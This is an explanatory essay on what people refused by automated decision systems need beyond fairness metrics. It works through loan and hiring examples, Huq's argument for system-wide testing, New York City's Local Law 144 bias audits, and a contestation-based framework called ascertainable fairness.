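# What people affected by automated decisions need beyond a fairness metric or a pass/fail verdict

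## What a metric, a verdict, an explanation and a justification each tell a refused applicant

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to produce the score that settles it. Banks use it to grant or refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, and public bodies to allocate benefits and university places. Much of this software learns from records of past cases, so old discrimination can carry over into new decisions, and on a larger scale. Since about 2008, a branch of computer science called algorithmic fairness has tried to measure and reduce such discrimination. Its measurements mainly serve the people who build the systems, and their value to the decision subject, the person the decision is about, is less clear.

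Take a woman whose loan application a lender's software has refused. She asks whether the decision was fair. The lender might send her any of these:

- a metric value: her group's approval rate is 0.79 times the other group's;
- a verdict: the system passed, or failed, a check for discrimination;
- an explanation: two recent defaults and a low income pushed her risk score over the lender's limit;
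- a justification: the lender sets the limit there to keep people out of debts they cannot carry, and holds every applicant to it.

In *Am I Being Treated Fairly?*, Suárez-Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025) consider the title's question from the position of someone like a refused loan applicant. They judge a metric value or a true/false result "insufficient and hard to understand", though useful as grounds for opening a dispute. They propose a framework called ascertainable fairness, in which she can contest the decision and receive a justification in reply. Another view is that she is safer if experts with access to the whole system test it on everyone's behalf. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that she needs evidence strong enough to overturn the decision by the lender's own standards, such as a wrong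 entry in her file, and that the usual kinds of explanation do not supply it.

### The metrics, on one table

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups or similar individuals. *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* (Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 20 definitions, of which a few are used most often. In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 stands for approval, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and G for the applicant's group.

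Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the same approval rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equalized odds is the proposal of Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It compares like with like. Among applicants who would repay, the approval rate must be the same in both groups, and likewise among applicants who would not:

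P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Calibration concerns the score behind the decision. If S is the estimated probability of repayment, a calibrated score has the same meaning whoever receives it:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

So among applicants with a score of 0.7, 70% repay in group A and 70% in group B.

Suppose that 100 people from each group apply to the lender. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 40 would. In both groups, the lender approves 75% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

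| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| – of these, approved | 45 | 30 |
| Would not repay | 40 | 60 |
| – of these, approved | 8 | 12 |
| Approved in all | 53 | 42 |
| Refused in all | 47 | 58 |

The applicant belongs to group B and is one of the 58.

The system's decisions on a single day pass one fairness test and fail another. Equalized odds holds exactly, because the 75% and 20% rates apply to both groups. Statistical parity does not hold, because the approval rates are 53% and 42%. Their ratio is 0.79, just under the common cut-off of 0.8, which Hardt and colleagues connect with the "80% rule" of the legal literature.

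The gap comes from the base rates, the shares of each group that would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, for a ratio of 0.67, which is even further below the cut-off. Hardt and colleagues criticize statistical parity for this, and add that a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. Equalized odds avoids both problems, but calculating it requires the "would repay" rows, which no lender has in full. As Ruggieri and colleagues point out, nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In group B, the lender can observe the outcome for 42 people but has to estimate it for the other 58, whereas calculating approval rates requires no such estimates.

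The table lists decisions but not scores, so it is not enough to check calibration. It is enough to check part of a weaker, related criterion called predictive value parity. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) describes this as the requirement that approvals be correct equally often across groups, and refusals too. The lender also fails this test, because 45 of the 53 people it approved in group A would repay (85%), compared with 30 of 42 in group B (71%).

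All of these compare groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people. It starts from a distance d(x, y) between two applicants, which is near 0 if they are alike in everything that matters to the loan and near 1 if they are not. Mx is the set of chances of approval and refusal that the system gives applicant x, and D measures the gap between two such sets. The system must satisfy D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), so if the applicant and a man who got the loan are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points.

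Somebody has to decide how to measure the distance between applicants. Dwork and colleagues imagined a public measure that a regulator might impose or a civil rights organisation might propose, and they counted access to such a measure among the most challenging parts of their scheme. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that people who are similar for one purpose may not be for another. The condition can also be met trivially, since a lender that refuses everybody treats similar applicants alike.

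A decision is counterfactually fair if the same person would have received it had she belonged to a different group. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) defines this using a causal model, a map of which facts about a person influence which others. If a female applicant had been a man, her pay might have been higher too, so whoever builds the model decides whether changing her sex also changes her pay. The longer preprint of *Am I Being Treated Fairly?* (2025) states that the definition is often of limited use in practice because it requires accurate causal models.

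### How a checker arrives at a verdict

The quickest way to get a pass/fail verdict is to set a threshold for a metric. The lender's ratio of 0.79 fails because somebody set the threshold at 0.8. If the lender had approved 43 people in group B instead of 42, the ratio would have been 0.81 and the verdict a pass, but the applicant would still have been refused. How the approval rates are compared also matters. The same rates give a ratio of 0.79 or a difference of 11 percentage points, and Ruggieri and colleagues cite earlier work in which the subgroups that fared worst by difference were not those that fared worst by ratio.

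The other way is to state a property and check whether it holds. For the applicant, a checker could change only the recorded sex in her file and run the software again. If the refusal stands, the result is "no discrimination found". Individual fairness can be checked this way too. The check fails as soon as it finds one pair of applicants whose treatment differs by more than the distance between them, so a pass requires checking all 19,900 pairs among the 200 applicants.

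A property check of the first sort is at least about her, but it can miss discrimination. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2025) gives a credit example in which the software ignores gender but relies on income, which is associated with gender. European law calls this indirect discrimination, and changing the recorded sex would not reveal it. Changing one attribute at a time can also miss discrimination based on a combination of attributes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a job applicant who would still have failed as a white person, and still have failed as a man, but would have got an interview as a white man. Each additional attribute multiplies the number of combinations to test.

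Before any of this, someone must choose the protected attributes, the characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination, and decide how to divide people into groups by them. For age, a checker might treat each year as its own group or use three bands with breaks at 30 and 60, and neither the law nor the data determines which to use. Regoli and colleagues call fairness in algorithms "a nearly meaningless requirement" until society makes such choices. Suárez-Ferreira and colleagues observe that a person may also identify with a group defined by a combination of traits that the organisation never examined.

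### Explanation and justification

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a factual account of the process that led to a decision, which succeeds if the recipient understands it. It defines a justification as a set of reasons for regarding the decision as legitimate, which the person affected could find reasonable.

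In one of their worked examples, an applicant has an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults. A method called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, starts from an average score of 0.4, adds 0.3 for the defaults and 0.2 for the income, and subtracts 0.1 for the job. The total of 0.8 is over the limit, so the software refuses her. From this breakdown she learns what counted against her and roughly how much.

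The refused applicant does not know why the limit is set where it is. Tajouri and colleagues make the same point with a simpler explanation, in which the applicant is told that her income is below the threshold needed to cover the monthly instalments safely. An applicant who hears only this may well doubt the threshold. In their justification for the case, they cite a credit policy meant to keep people from taking on financial risks they cannot bear. They add that the threshold was set using statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that people close to it can get another product or a second assessment. She may still dislike the outcome, but she has reasons she can agree or disagree with.

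Philosophers make the same distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give the example of a man who donates blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and wants the free test. His motive fully explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

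A decision can also have a respectable justification and a quite different explanation. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company that rejects every job candidate from outside one affluent neighbourhood and says that it wants to support the local economy. That reason sounds decent, but the real one may be to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse candidates. A person who receives only the justification cannot tell whether it is the real reason. Explanations can be unreliable too. Babic and colleagues argue that SHAP and similar methods fit a simpler substitute model to the decision after the fact, and so rationalise the decision without showing how the original model reached it.

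"Justified" is also ambiguous because it applies both to beliefs and to acts. The lender's belief that the applicant will probably default is justified if the model is reliable, which its record on past cases can show. Refusing her is an act, and needs more justification than that. On the table's figures, a lender who knew only her group would have good evidence that she is less likely to repay than someone from group A (40% against 60%). If the groups are women and men, refusing her on that ground would still be discrimination. Huang and Grote call the justification of beliefs epistemic and the justification of acts moral. They treat epistemic justification as a precondition of moral justification, since an unreliable model will almost inevitably be unfair to somebody.

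Authors use "justification" in different ways. Huang and Grote apply it only to the decision to use a model at all on the whole population of applicants. Tajouri and colleagues, like Suárez-Ferreira and colleagues, also want a justification for each individual refusal. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, ask for an understanding of why the decision is correct, which is more demanding than asking for reasons that a reasonable person could accept.

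### Recourse and contestation

Suppose the lender adds that she would have got the loan with 100 euros more a month. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in her file would have changed the result. It offers her recourse, meaning something she can do before she applies again. Contestation is a challenge that someone has to answer, made against the decision or the data, rule or metric behind it.

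Recourse and contestation start from opposite assumptions about whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. In recourse, as Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, she accepts that she would not have repaid, and changes her circumstances so that she gets the loan and repays it. In contestation, she maintains that she would have repaid and wants the decision corrected. Huang and Grote note that recourse is aimed at a future decision and contestation at a past one. They also note that recourse is cooperative, while contestation sets her against a lender with little wish to help her find its mistakes, so she has to find them herself.

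For that reason, a single counterfactual will rarely help an applicant both obtain credit and contest the refusal. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a borrower who learns that the bank would have approved the credit at the age of 50 or younger. This is useless as recourse, but it could start a court case as evidence of age discrimination. The 100 euros example gives the applicant a plan but nothing to object to. A lender that chooses which counterfactual to send therefore has some control over whether she tries to earn more or complains.

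How much evidence the applicant must show is also a choice. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that would oblige the lender to review its decision from evidence that would oblige the lender to reverse it. They require only the first kind, evidence of a serious possibility of error. If the review finds that the decision was wrong, she is owed redress, meaning reversal, compensation or some other remedy.

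### Substantive and procedural fairness

The ethics guidelines published in 2019 by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI divide fairness into two parts. The substantive part is an equal and just distribution of benefits and costs, with individuals and groups free from unfair bias, discrimination and stigmatisation. The procedural part is the ability to contest decisions made by AI systems and the people operating them, and to seek effective redress. Under the guidelines, this requires that the responsible body be identifiable and that its decision-making be explainable.

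Metrics and verdicts belong to the substantive part, while explanation, contestation and redress belong to the procedural part. Neither part guarantees the other. The lender in the table could satisfy equalized odds exactly and still give the applicant no address to write to, while another lender could handle appeals patiently and courteously but use a biased model.

Suárez Ferreira and colleagues find many tools for the substantive side, but few made for her. Their preprint lists eleven methods that use counterfactual explanations to examine fairness, and does not claim that the list is complete. Nine are for developers, policymakers or other decision-makers, and two are also useful to ordinary users. She also lacks the data. To calculate the 0.79 herself, she would need the lender's decisions on the other 199 applicants, so she has to trust either the lender or an independent body that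 has examined it. The researchers do not think such reliance is wrong in itself. People take prescribed drugs without checking their safety because the drugs have met set standards and the prescriber is qualified and accountable. The researchers object that ADM has no established oversight of that kind, which leaves the checking to her.

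## The view that testing the whole system protects people best

Supporters of system-wide testing agree that the refused applicant cannot check the lender's software herself, and conclude that nobody should expect her to. They would give the lender's records to people with the skill to analyse them and the power to make the lender change its software. Fixing the software would then protect every later applicant, including those who would never have complained.

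### Discrimination that one applicant cannot see

The applicant's refusal letter would read the same whether or not the software treated her group worse. Any difference would show up only in approval rates, which take many cases to measure. On the day in the table, the lender approved 53 of 100 people in group A and 42 of 100 in group B. Even someone with all 200 files could not rule out luck, because a gap of 11 points or more would turn up on roughly one day in seven if both groups were equally likely to be approved. If the gap persisted over a hundred such days, with 10,000 applicants in each group, luck would no longer be a plausible explanation, but the analyst would still have to work out how much of the gap came from base rates.

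Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that discrimination can be easier to prove when software makes the decisions than when people do. A loan officer can invent a respectable reason afterwards, or may not know the real one, and nobody can rerun the officer's judgment on the same file with one detail changed. An investigator can run that test with software on thousands of files, and can also examine what its builders told it to predict, which facts they let it use and which past cases they trained it on. Kleinberg and colleagues write that this can provide "crucial forms of transparency that are otherwise unavailable", but only if the law makes firms keep the records and open them to investigators.

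A well-known American case fits this argument only in part. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, sued iTutorGroup, a company that hires online English tutors. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants as a result. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. Each of these applicants saw only a rejection, but according to the EEOC's complaint, one applied again with the same details and a later date of birth, and got an interview.

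One person uncovered the rule by testing a single file, and a public agency then obtained money for the whole group. The rule was unusually easy to find because a fixed age limit changes the result at once. If the software had only taken a few points off older applicants' scores, many would still have got through. Comparing one pair of applications could easily have failed to reveal the deduction, and an investigator would have needed the company's records to find it.

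### Huq's argument against individual review

The legal scholar Aziz Huq makes the fullest argument for putting the system before the individual case. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) thinks people should not be entitled to have a human decide their case, as European data protection law partly provides, and proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The article covers state decisions, such as those on welfare and bail, where officials decide many cases and have enough past data to make predictions.

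Huq opens with a hard case, that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it, so it seems obvious that everyone should have such a person to turn to.

Huq points out that people design every automated decision system, choose its data and set its goal, so every decision already involves humans. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person reviews the case after the software has classified someone.

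Huq argues that the law treats accuracy as a matter of how often errors occur. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that some convictions will be mistaken. On this view, an error in one case is not in itself a legal or moral wrong, and what matters in Taylor's case is whether the system that classified her was flawed.

Huq then cites evidence that human reviewers add errors of their own. In 2005 the US Supreme Court stopped treating the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple non-computer algorithm, as binding on judges. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate by overriding a risk score.

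The lender's figures show how a fairly good reviewer could do harm. Of the 105 people refused that day, 25 would have repaid and 80 would not. Suppose a reviewer looks at all of them and reverses 60% of the wrong refusals but also 20% of the right ones. That corrects 15 errors and creates 16. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

(share of wrong refusals reversed) × 25 > (share of right refusals reversed) × 80

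so the reviewer must be more than 3.2 times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a right one. This calculation counts a bad loan and a wrongly refused loan as equally serious, which the applicant may well dispute.

Huq argues that limiting review to people who ask for it does not solve the problem, because the people who appeal are not necessarily those with the best case. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, an essay for the magazine Psyche, Huq imagines that mostly wealthy parents object to their children's low grades, even though the grades are correct, and that fallible officials give way. Reversing a correct decision also harms other people. In a welfare programme with a fixed budget, money paid to someone who does not qualify cannot go to someone who does.

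Huq adds that a person's reasons often cannot affect the decision. If the law lists the facts that count, raising a different kind of fact won't change the outcome. If the software lacks a fact that ought to count, officials should add it for everybody, and correcting cases one at a time may delay that fix. Huq also does not accept that a human decision is always more respectful. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have a hurried official review her failings, and may prefer a machine.

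The person is left with a claim "to be treated by a well-calibrated instrument", in the words of the Psyche essay. At a minimum, Huq would require the software to avoid flawed training data and meet the industry's common standards of performance. People could enforce this in court. Huq largely leaves the question of how the proposal would secure due process, privacy and equality to later work. Under the proposal, officials also should not use machines for moral judgments, or where there is nothing measurable to predict. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) sums up Huq's position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

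The argument is strong when reviewers second-guess predictions but weaker in Taylor's own case. A probation officer who overrides a risk score replaces one forecast with another. Taylor complained that the check had flagged her in error, a claim an official can compare with the facts. A reviewer limited to such factual questions might easily pass the 3.2 test, and the override studies provide little evidence about that kind of review. Huq does accept that individual review, alongside audits, might help diagnose faults in a system. Measuring calibration by industry standards is also a problem, since a whole industry's standards may be low.

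Ben Green is much more suspicious of government algorithms than Huq, but he also doubts that a human reviewer protects people much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require, and that their presence makes faulty software seem respectable. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that any human oversight works, before it adopts the algorithm. The public would then review that justification.

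### What makes people trust a medicine

The comparison with prescribed drugs rests on a more general idea about trust, which Keith Dowding and Brad Taylor (2024) develop in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* using the economics of principals and agents. A principal, such as a client, hires an agent, such as a lawyer, whose work the client cannot follow. Licences, reputations, courts, and the option of going to another lawyer make this arrangement tolerable. Dowding and Taylor argue that complex software is too hard for its users to monitor directly, so trust in it should also rest on institutions.

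A manufacturer has to run trials before it can sell a drug, and a regulator can refuse approval or withdraw it later. But trials are often too small to reveal rare side effects, which come to light when patients tell their doctors about them. So even in medicine, the standard example of system-wide testing, testers need a way to hear from individuals.

Legislators could provide the oversight that Suárez-Ferreira and colleagues find missing from automated decision-making, but have been slow to do so even for software governments use themselves. City & State (2026) reports that New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, found in 2025 that the state had no effective framework for governing its agencies' AI. New York City had only partly carried out 2023 advice on governing its own AI.

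The analogy has a second problem, which would remain under any regulator. A patient takes a medicine for her own benefit and can often switch to another, whereas a lender uses software for the lender's benefit. In Dowding and Taylor's terms, the lender is the principal, and institutions that help principals choose trustworthy software may do nothing for the woman who is refused a loan. Testing protects her only if the testers check for harm to applicants as well as losses to the lender.

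### Rights that leave the work to the individual

Some critics also favour testing whole systems because individual rights are hard for people to use. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", the assumption that a legal right to information protects people, although most lack the time, money and expertise to use it. They compare this with online privacy, where the law relied on consent and people clicked "agree" without reading. They see more promise in the parts of European data protection law that put duties on organisations, such as assessing a system's risks before using it, building in safeguards and seeking certification.

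In *Where Fairness Fails*, Anna Lauren Hoffmann (2019) criticises work on fair algorithms for borrowing the habits of discrimination law. She argues that researchers look for a culprit, such as a prejudiced programmer or a biased dataset, tend to consider one kind of disadvantage at a time, and concentrate on how a system distributes a few goods such as jobs and loans. They overlook the social arrangements that put some people ahead in the first place. For example, a hiring tool that favours unbroken careers might be adjusted until men and women pass at equal rates, and still penalise anyone who had stopped work to care for a relative. Giving each rejected candidate an appeal would not change that preference, since every appeal would be about whether the employer had applied it correctly.

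None of these critics has to believe that a good metric settles the matter. To say that individuals cannot do the checking is to say something about who should do it, and leaves open what they should measure. Hoffmann's argument counts against metrics at least as much as against appeals. Regoli and colleagues warn that organisations can pick whichever simple test makes a system look ethical, a practice known as fairwashing. They also describe how equal results for large groups can hide unequal results within them. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four groups and advances these numbers:

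| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 30 | 50 | 80 of 200 |
| White applicants | 50 | 30 | 80 of 200 |
| All | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

Men and women advance at the same rate overall, and so do people of each race, yet Black women advance at 30% and Black men at 50%. An auditor can look for this by testing combined groups, but some of these soon contain too few people for a reliable conclusion.

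Suárez-Ferreira and colleagues point out that an operator may alter some decisions after the software has made them, to correct a group fairness metric. That may be unfair to a particular person, who has no way of knowing about it unless the operator discloses it.

### An audit law in practice

New York City has made testing compulsory for private employers that use automated tools in hiring and promotion. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the city's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, as the world's first law requiring firms to commission and publish bias audits of commercial software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers may not use such a tool in the city unless they have ensured that it had an independent bias audit within the past year and have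 given the required notices. They must also post a summary of the audit on their websites.

The summary consists mainly of an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. That share may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. If men and women are equally likely to score above the median, an employer that interviews only the top 5% could publish a ratio of 1 while interviewing hardly any women.

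Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose ratio is 0.3 has met its duty under the law by publishing that figure, though the employer may be breaking other laws. In Illinois, by contrast, amendments to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice that they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

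Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

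These numbers do not prove that employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city's rules cover a tool if its output is the only factor in a decision, or the most important one, or if the employer uses it to override other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters look at a score along with everything else can decide that it is exempt, and does not have to tell anyone. When an employer's website shows no audit, an outsider therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has nothing to report, a situation Wright and colleagues named "null compliance."

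The published results also look better or worse depending on whether one counts ratios or audits. In the 13 separate reports that Wright and colleagues found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. In a larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because one audit contains many ratios. In the larger collection, every ratio below 0.8 came from comparing applicants by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

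Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these people far outnumbered the rest. Auditors leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between

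s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower figure assumes that all the unidentified people belonged to the group and failed, and the upper one that they all belonged to it and advanced. In the example above, 50 applicants of unknown sex would put the women's rate anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150. If the men's rate stays at 0.5, the true ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2, compared with the published 0.8. Across the audits that disclosed enough to calculate this range, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though the lower figure rests on a deliberately extreme assumption. When the researchers assumed instead that the unidentified applicants resembled the identified ones, the share fell to 28%.

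Some audits had little connection with real applicants. The law allows artificial "test data" where there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one, the auditor had produced the candidates' scores with a random number generator. Some vendors still made strong claims about their audits. One wrote in the public version that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but apparently did not include the number of applicants in each group.

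When Gerchick and colleagues finished their paper, they knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's compliance reviews. Among 32 companies, the agency had found one case of non-compliance and the comptroller's staff found 17 possible ones, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

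DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. (DCI sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.) The agency may now have the means to carry out the recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes more money, more staff and generally more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

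### What a rejected candidate can do with the ratio

Suppose a New York employer rejects a woman, and its website gives an impact ratio of 0.74 for women. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, so she could include the figure in a complaint to the EEOC, or a lawyer could cite it when asking for the employer's own records. It would not prove her case, because the EEOC calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" and a group figure cannot show whether the software would have advanced her if she had been a man.

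She may not even be able to tell whether the number describes the employer that rejected her. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so that employer may have contributed few or none of the cases. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the jobs for which employers had used the tool. The duty to publish a ratio also does not require anyone to look at her application again.

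Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to require a public register of audits, a standard format, permanent copies of old reports and tests that cover more protected groups. The broader tests would matter to people like the tutors iTutorGroup rejected. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to examine age, so an employer with the same age limits could publish the required audit without revealing them. A rejected tutor would still learn more by reapplying with a different date of birth.

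## The view that people need contestation and justification

One of the tutors that iTutorGroup rejected had to give a false date of birth to find out why. Suárez-Ferreira and colleagues want automated systems to allow such experiments openly. Anyone the software rejected could change a detail, resubmit their file and take what they learned to the organisation, which would have to respond. They call this ability ascertainable fairness and treat it as an epistemic right, meaning a right to obtain, evaluate and challenge the information behind decisions about one's life.

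### From the metric to the dispute

They start by pointing out that a lender reporting a fairness metric has already chosen which metric to use and which attributes to compare. Suppose that groups A and B in the lender's table are men and women, and that the refused applicant is a single mother who works part-time. She may suspect that this combination counted against her. The lender's ratio of 0.79 compares all women with all men, so it can't show whether she is right.

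Letting a loan applicant choose which attributes a fairness metric compares would still only give her another number. Say the lender approves 30% of part-time single parents and 50% of everyone else. The gap might come from prejudice in the lender's old records, from lower incomes, or from a policy that nobody has reviewed for years. Some differences in treatment are warranted, but the size of the gap isn't enough to tell whether this one is. Somebody has to give a reason for the difference. That reason may be a bad one, so she must be able to challenge it rather than leave the lender to judge its own reasons.

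The metric can still supply grounds for a challenge. Because the ratio is 0.79, the applicant is entitled to ask why the lender approves women less often. The lender might reply that it approves the same share of men and women who would repay, and that fewer women would repay. She can answer that the lender is only estimating whether the women it refused, including her, would have repaid. The lender then has to defend its estimates, which neither the ratio nor a pass on equalized odds would have required by itself.

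A supporter of system-wide testing could accept all of this and still ask why the affected person should be the one to object, when an auditor with access to the records could demand the same defence. Suárez-Ferreira and colleagues would reply that people experience unfairness individually, and that the organisation may not consider the attributes that matter to them. That is a good reason to let the affected person start an inquiry, but a weaker reason to make them pursue it alone.

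### The framework, followed through one refusal

The first of the framework's four components is a tool for checking predictions. It queries the lender's software, builds a model that imitates it, and tests for bias on the attributes the applicant selects. She could compare the decision on her own file with decisions on copies that differ only in sex, working hours or family status. She still could not check equalized odds, because queries cannot reveal who would have repaid.

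The second tool checks recourse. Suppose refused women would need, on average, 100 euros more a month to get the loan, and refused men only 40. Everyone faces the same limit, but the refused women are further from it on average. Suárez-Ferreira and colleagues count it as discrimination if a person's group or personal characteristics make a decision harder for her to change, even when the decision looks fair by standard metrics.

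The third component is the contestation mechanism, in which the applicant presents an argument and the system must respond with a justification. The exchange uses the results of both tools and the lender's explanation. Whether software can conduct such an exchange is a separate question. A "ground generation" tool would help an applicant who cannot put her grievance into words. The fourth component is a channel for reporting the lender to a regulator and asking for an audit.

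The applicant knows that two recent defaults and a low income pushed her score over the limit. Her dialogue with the lender can end in three ways.

- **She accepts the justification.** She asks why two defaults outweigh a stable job. The lender replies that the limit keeps people out of debts they cannot carry, and shows that it holds every applicant to it. She finds this reasonable, and the refusal stands.
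- **She exposes an error or discrimination.** One of the defaults belongs to another woman with the same name. The lender cannot justify counting it, so the redress mechanism starts. The lender may have to change the decision, compensate her and correct whatever mixed up the files, so that it does not happen to somebody else.
- **They disagree.** She thinks the limit is unfair to part-time workers, the lender defends it, and neither gives way. She can then ask the regulator for an audit.

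She can also request an audit after exposing an error, for instance if she doubts that the lender will fix the cause.

The framework has no separate outcome for a person who gives up halfway because she is tired, or because she needs the money now and has borrowed it elsewhere. A lender counting its complaints could easily record her silence as agreement. Suárez-Ferreira and colleagues also describe the call for an audit as a step for someone who has already confirmed how she was treated and wants a regulator to validate it. But in the third ending, the person disagrees with the lender without having confirmed anything, and the audit may find that the lender was right.

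### What she may contest, and what the lender must disclose

The list of possible challenges is long. With the running example filled in, it looks like this:

| What she contests | Her objection might be |
|---|---|
| The system's suitability for the task | Software should not decide on this kind of loan. |
| The decision | She would have repaid. |
| The use or omission of an attribute, or of a combination | The lender counted her part-time hours and ignored ten years of rent paid on time. |
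| The importance of an attribute | Two defaults should not outweigh a stable job. |
| The fairness metric | Equalized odds means little if the lender has to guess who would repay. |
| The fairness or validity of a prediction, explanation or recourse | A man in her position would need a smaller pay rise. |
| The result in a similar case | A colleague with the same record got the loan. |
| The application of a rule | The rule covers defaults in the past two years, and hers are older. |
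| An internal rule that emerges in the dialogue | The lender adjusts some scores after the software has run. |
| A justification | If the limit protects borrowers, the lender should not be offering her a dearer loan. |

Because the metric is on the list, the lender cannot end the dispute by pointing to a pass. It cannot rely on a true explanation either. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025), which Slavkovik and Suárez co-wrote, gives the example of a lender who explains that it took the applicant's age into account. This may help her understand the refusal, but it does not justify it under anti-discrimination law. The lender would also have to explain how the refusal follows from its policy, for example that a loan must end before the borrower retires. The paper also notes that if a computer is to help arbitrate, the institution must decide in advance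 which kinds of argument and evidence it will admit, and accepts that people might want to contest those rules too.

For any of this to work, the lender must meet five requirements. Its software has to accept unlimited submissions with new data and return a decision each time. The lender has to disclose every attribute the software uses, explain each decision and identify the smallest changes that would alter it, and have a way to compensate people and prevent a repeat. It also has to state which fairness criteria it applies and publish the value for each.

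Unlimited submissions would be the hardest of these to get from a real lender. An applicant who can test a hundred versions of her file can learn where the cutoff for approval is and, if she is dishonest, which answer to falsify. A competitor could use the same access to copy the model. Suárez-Ferreira and colleagues do not discuss these risks, but their suggestion that regulators should probably build the two checking tools would reduce them. A public body could then run the queries and keep the imitation model private.

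They acknowledge other gaps. People without training may find metrics and explanations hard to interpret, even with simplified tools. Organisations should provide the contestation mechanism, but it is unclear who would build the tool that helps a person find her argument, and the mechanism is "still unexplored". Channels for reporting an unfair system barely exist outside the legal routes, which many people find confusing. The framework also covers only fully automated decisions, so it would need adapting for a bank where an employee looks at the score before refusing an application.

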